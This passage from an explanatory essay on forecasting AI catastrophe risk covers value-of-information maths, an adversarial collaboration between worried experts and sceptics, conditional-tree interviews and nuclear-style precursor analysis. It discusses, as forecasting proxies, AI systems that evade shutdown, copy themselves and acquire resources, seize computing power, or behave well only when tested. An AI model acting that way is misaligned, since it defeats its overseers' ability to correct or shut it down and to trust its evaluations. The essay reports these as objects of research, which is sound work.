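By Bayes' theorem, the forecaster should raise the estimate to 12/109, or 11%, if the event happens and lower it to 18/891, or 2.0%, if it doesn't.

The value of information measures how far the answer is expected to move the forecaster. Write p for the original estimate and p′ for the updated one. The size of the update is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

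K(p′, p) = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of K over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Here K is 0.066 if the event happens and 0.0019 if it doesn't, so

value of information = 0.109 × 0.066 + 0.891 × 0.0019 = 0.0089

This equals the improvement in the log score for the 2100 question that the forecaster expects from learning the answer. The maximum comes from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen:

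maximum = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = 0.135

The proxy question therefore provides 6.6% of the maximum. The event would almost quadruple the estimate, but the forecaster thinks it has only an 11% chance of happening, and its absence would change the estimate little.

### The search for questions that would settle the argument

The eight-week debate was the follow-up to the XPT that Karger described. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could change their minds. Eleven of the 22 participants were worried about AI, and the other 11, including nine superforecasters, were sceptics. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

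The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups stayed this far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Such limited movement is not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

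The sceptics and the worried group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. Dividing their estimates of catastrophe by these figures gives risks of roughly 0.13% and 23% if AI reaches this level. Even a perfect forecast of when it will do so would therefore resolve almost none of their disagreement about catastrophe.

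Timing matters again if arrival is defined more strictly. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that limited physical abilities would hold AI back, or that many tasks would still need people. But existing forecasting records mostly cover benchmarks, and accuracy on benchmarks may be weak evidence of accuracy about when AI will take control of the future.

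Participants and organisers suggested about 250 proxy questions and made forecasts on the most promising ones. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues show how the answer would affect two participants whose disagreement was typical on this question.

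| Participant | Current estimate | Chance of "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Sceptic | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

The two are now 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Combining their views gives a 22% chance of "yes", so the expected gap after the answer is 21.7 points, one point smaller than today. That is a reduction of about 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35% because they measure disagreement by log scores instead of percentage points.

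For this pair, the gap narrows only if the evaluator finds nothing, and then mostly because the worried participant becomes less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a "yes", raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

Familiar measures of AI progress did worse. The median participant in each group expected to learn nothing about catastrophe from whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles by itself. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved new mathematical problems and 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%, so the two groups would have moved in opposite directions.

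The most informative questions for each group were about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, this meant superforecasters becoming more worried, and for the worried group, it meant well-known AI safety researchers becoming less worried. These questions resolve by 2030, but like reciprocal scoring, they measure opinions rather than accuracy.

### Conditional trees

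The institute also tried to find better questions through interviews. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Each person described a chain of events at successive dates and said how much each event would raise or lower that risk. The researchers call this chain a conditional tree because each step depends on the ones before it.

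The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers then chose a smaller set for longer consideration. The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant.

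Even so, the best interview question for 2030 provided only 3.55% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The interview question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. On average, the superforecasters would multiply their extinction estimate by about 13 if this happened, while a separate group of 11 worried experts would roughly double theirs.

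One superforecaster's strong reaction accounted for much of that question's high score. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing. All eight superforecasters put the risk below 1% and had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so their ratings may not represent those of other forecasters.

Conditional forecasts can also change greatly with the time people spend on them. In the adversarial collaboration, participants considered whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. The worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% in a version meant to take ten minutes and 17% in one meant to take an hour. The 17% was lower than their estimate without the disasters. Differences in wording may have contributed, but a proxy is hard to use if people can't say reliably whether it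 should raise or lower their estimate.

### Why an update is not a recalibration

In the example of the AI system that evades shutdown, the forecaster moves from 3% to 11% in response to a new event. Recalibration would change the 3% itself because the forecaster's earlier probabilities had proved too high or too low. A forecaster can update correctly on every new event and still be badly calibrated.

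The update depends on the forecaster's own assumptions, which may be wrong. If AI systems would evade shutdown in 30% of futures without a catastrophe, instead of 10%, then seeing them do so should raise the estimate only to 12/303, or 4.0%. A track record could improve the forecaster's probability that AI systems will evade shutdown, but we can't use it to test the assumption that they do so in 40% of futures that end in catastrophe, because nobody has observed such a future.

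Proxy questions also can't remove a bias that forecasters don't know they have. Before the answer arrives, the two possible updates in the example average out at the original 3%:

0.109 × 11% + 0.891 × 2.0% = 3%

A forecaster who expected the answer to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already. This limits how much a sceptic can expect any proxy to change their mind. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it above 1%.

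An outside analyst could still use the answers to weight the two groups, as with the XPT's question about Bostrom. The worried group gave a median chance of 25% that, by the end of 2030, an evaluator would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics' median was 1%. A "yes" would favour the worried group by 25 to 1, while a "no" would favour the sceptics by only 1.3 to 1. The institute leaves open how much this should change trust in anyone's estimate for 2100.

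McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would when the questions resolve. This would test whether people can predict their own reactions. A sceptic who predicted they would go from 0.1% to 1% but stayed at 0.1% would have made a poor conditional forecast, though the original 0.1% could still be right.

### Small failures as evidence about large ones

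Past AI incidents might seem a better proxy, since they show what AI does rather than what people expect it to do. Nuclear safety has a well-developed method for learning from past incidents.

Serious damage to a reactor's core is too rare for regulators to estimate its frequency well by counting accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore also studies precursors, events in which some of a plant's protections failed but the core survived. Its analysts model the plant with the failed equipment unavailable and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too.

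Suppose reactors run for a combined 1,000 years without any core damage. Twenty events each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to it, and one had a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of accidents is

20 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.04

or one in 25,000 reactor-years. Counting accidents alone would show only that the rate is probably below about one in 333 reactor-years, by the rule of three.

A precursor can also reveal a particular danger in advance. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they recognised the problem in time. A similar sequence at Three Mile Island in 1979 melted part of the core.

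The same calculation for AI would multiply the number of incidents of each type by the chance that such an incident leads to catastrophe. Companies and researchers can count incidents, but estimating the chance of catastrophe requires knowing how small events relate to large ones, which astronomers know for asteroids but nobody knows for AI. The Cosmos Institute draws a similar contrast with COVID-19, where epidemiologists put data on hospital admissions into models and could check the results against deaths. As with the emergent constraints used in climate science, a correlation would be much more convincing if researchers understood its cause.

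A model of AI incidents would have to include the safeguards that remain after a small failure, and whether they fail independently. Suppose an AI system has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million attempts. But if one in 100 of the first safeguard's failures has a cause that also defeats the other two, such as stolen administrator access, all three fail about once in 10,000 attempts. The first safeguard fails equally often in both cases, so counting its failures can't distinguish them.

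For small failures to help predict large ones, both would also have to happen in similar ways. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice and an AI system that deliberately seizes computing power may have little in common, so a fall in the first kind of incident would be weak evidence about the second. An AI system, unlike a faulty valve, might also behave well when tested and misbehave only when it has a good chance of success. In that case, a low number of incidents could make the system look safer than it is.

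The count also has to allow for how much the technology is used and how it changes. If the number of AI agents grows tenfold and reported incidents double, incidents per agent have fallen by 80%, unless people have become less likely to report them. Reactors keep much the same design for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months, so old incidents may involve systems that nobody uses any more.

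Finally, small disasters can make large ones less likely by prompting people to act. Some forecasters on the LEAP panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. One question in the conditional-trees study took this into account: whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The superforecasters would multiply their extinction estimate by about 23 if both happened. To use incidents as precursors, researchers would therefore need to record both the harm each one caused and what companies and governments changed afterward.
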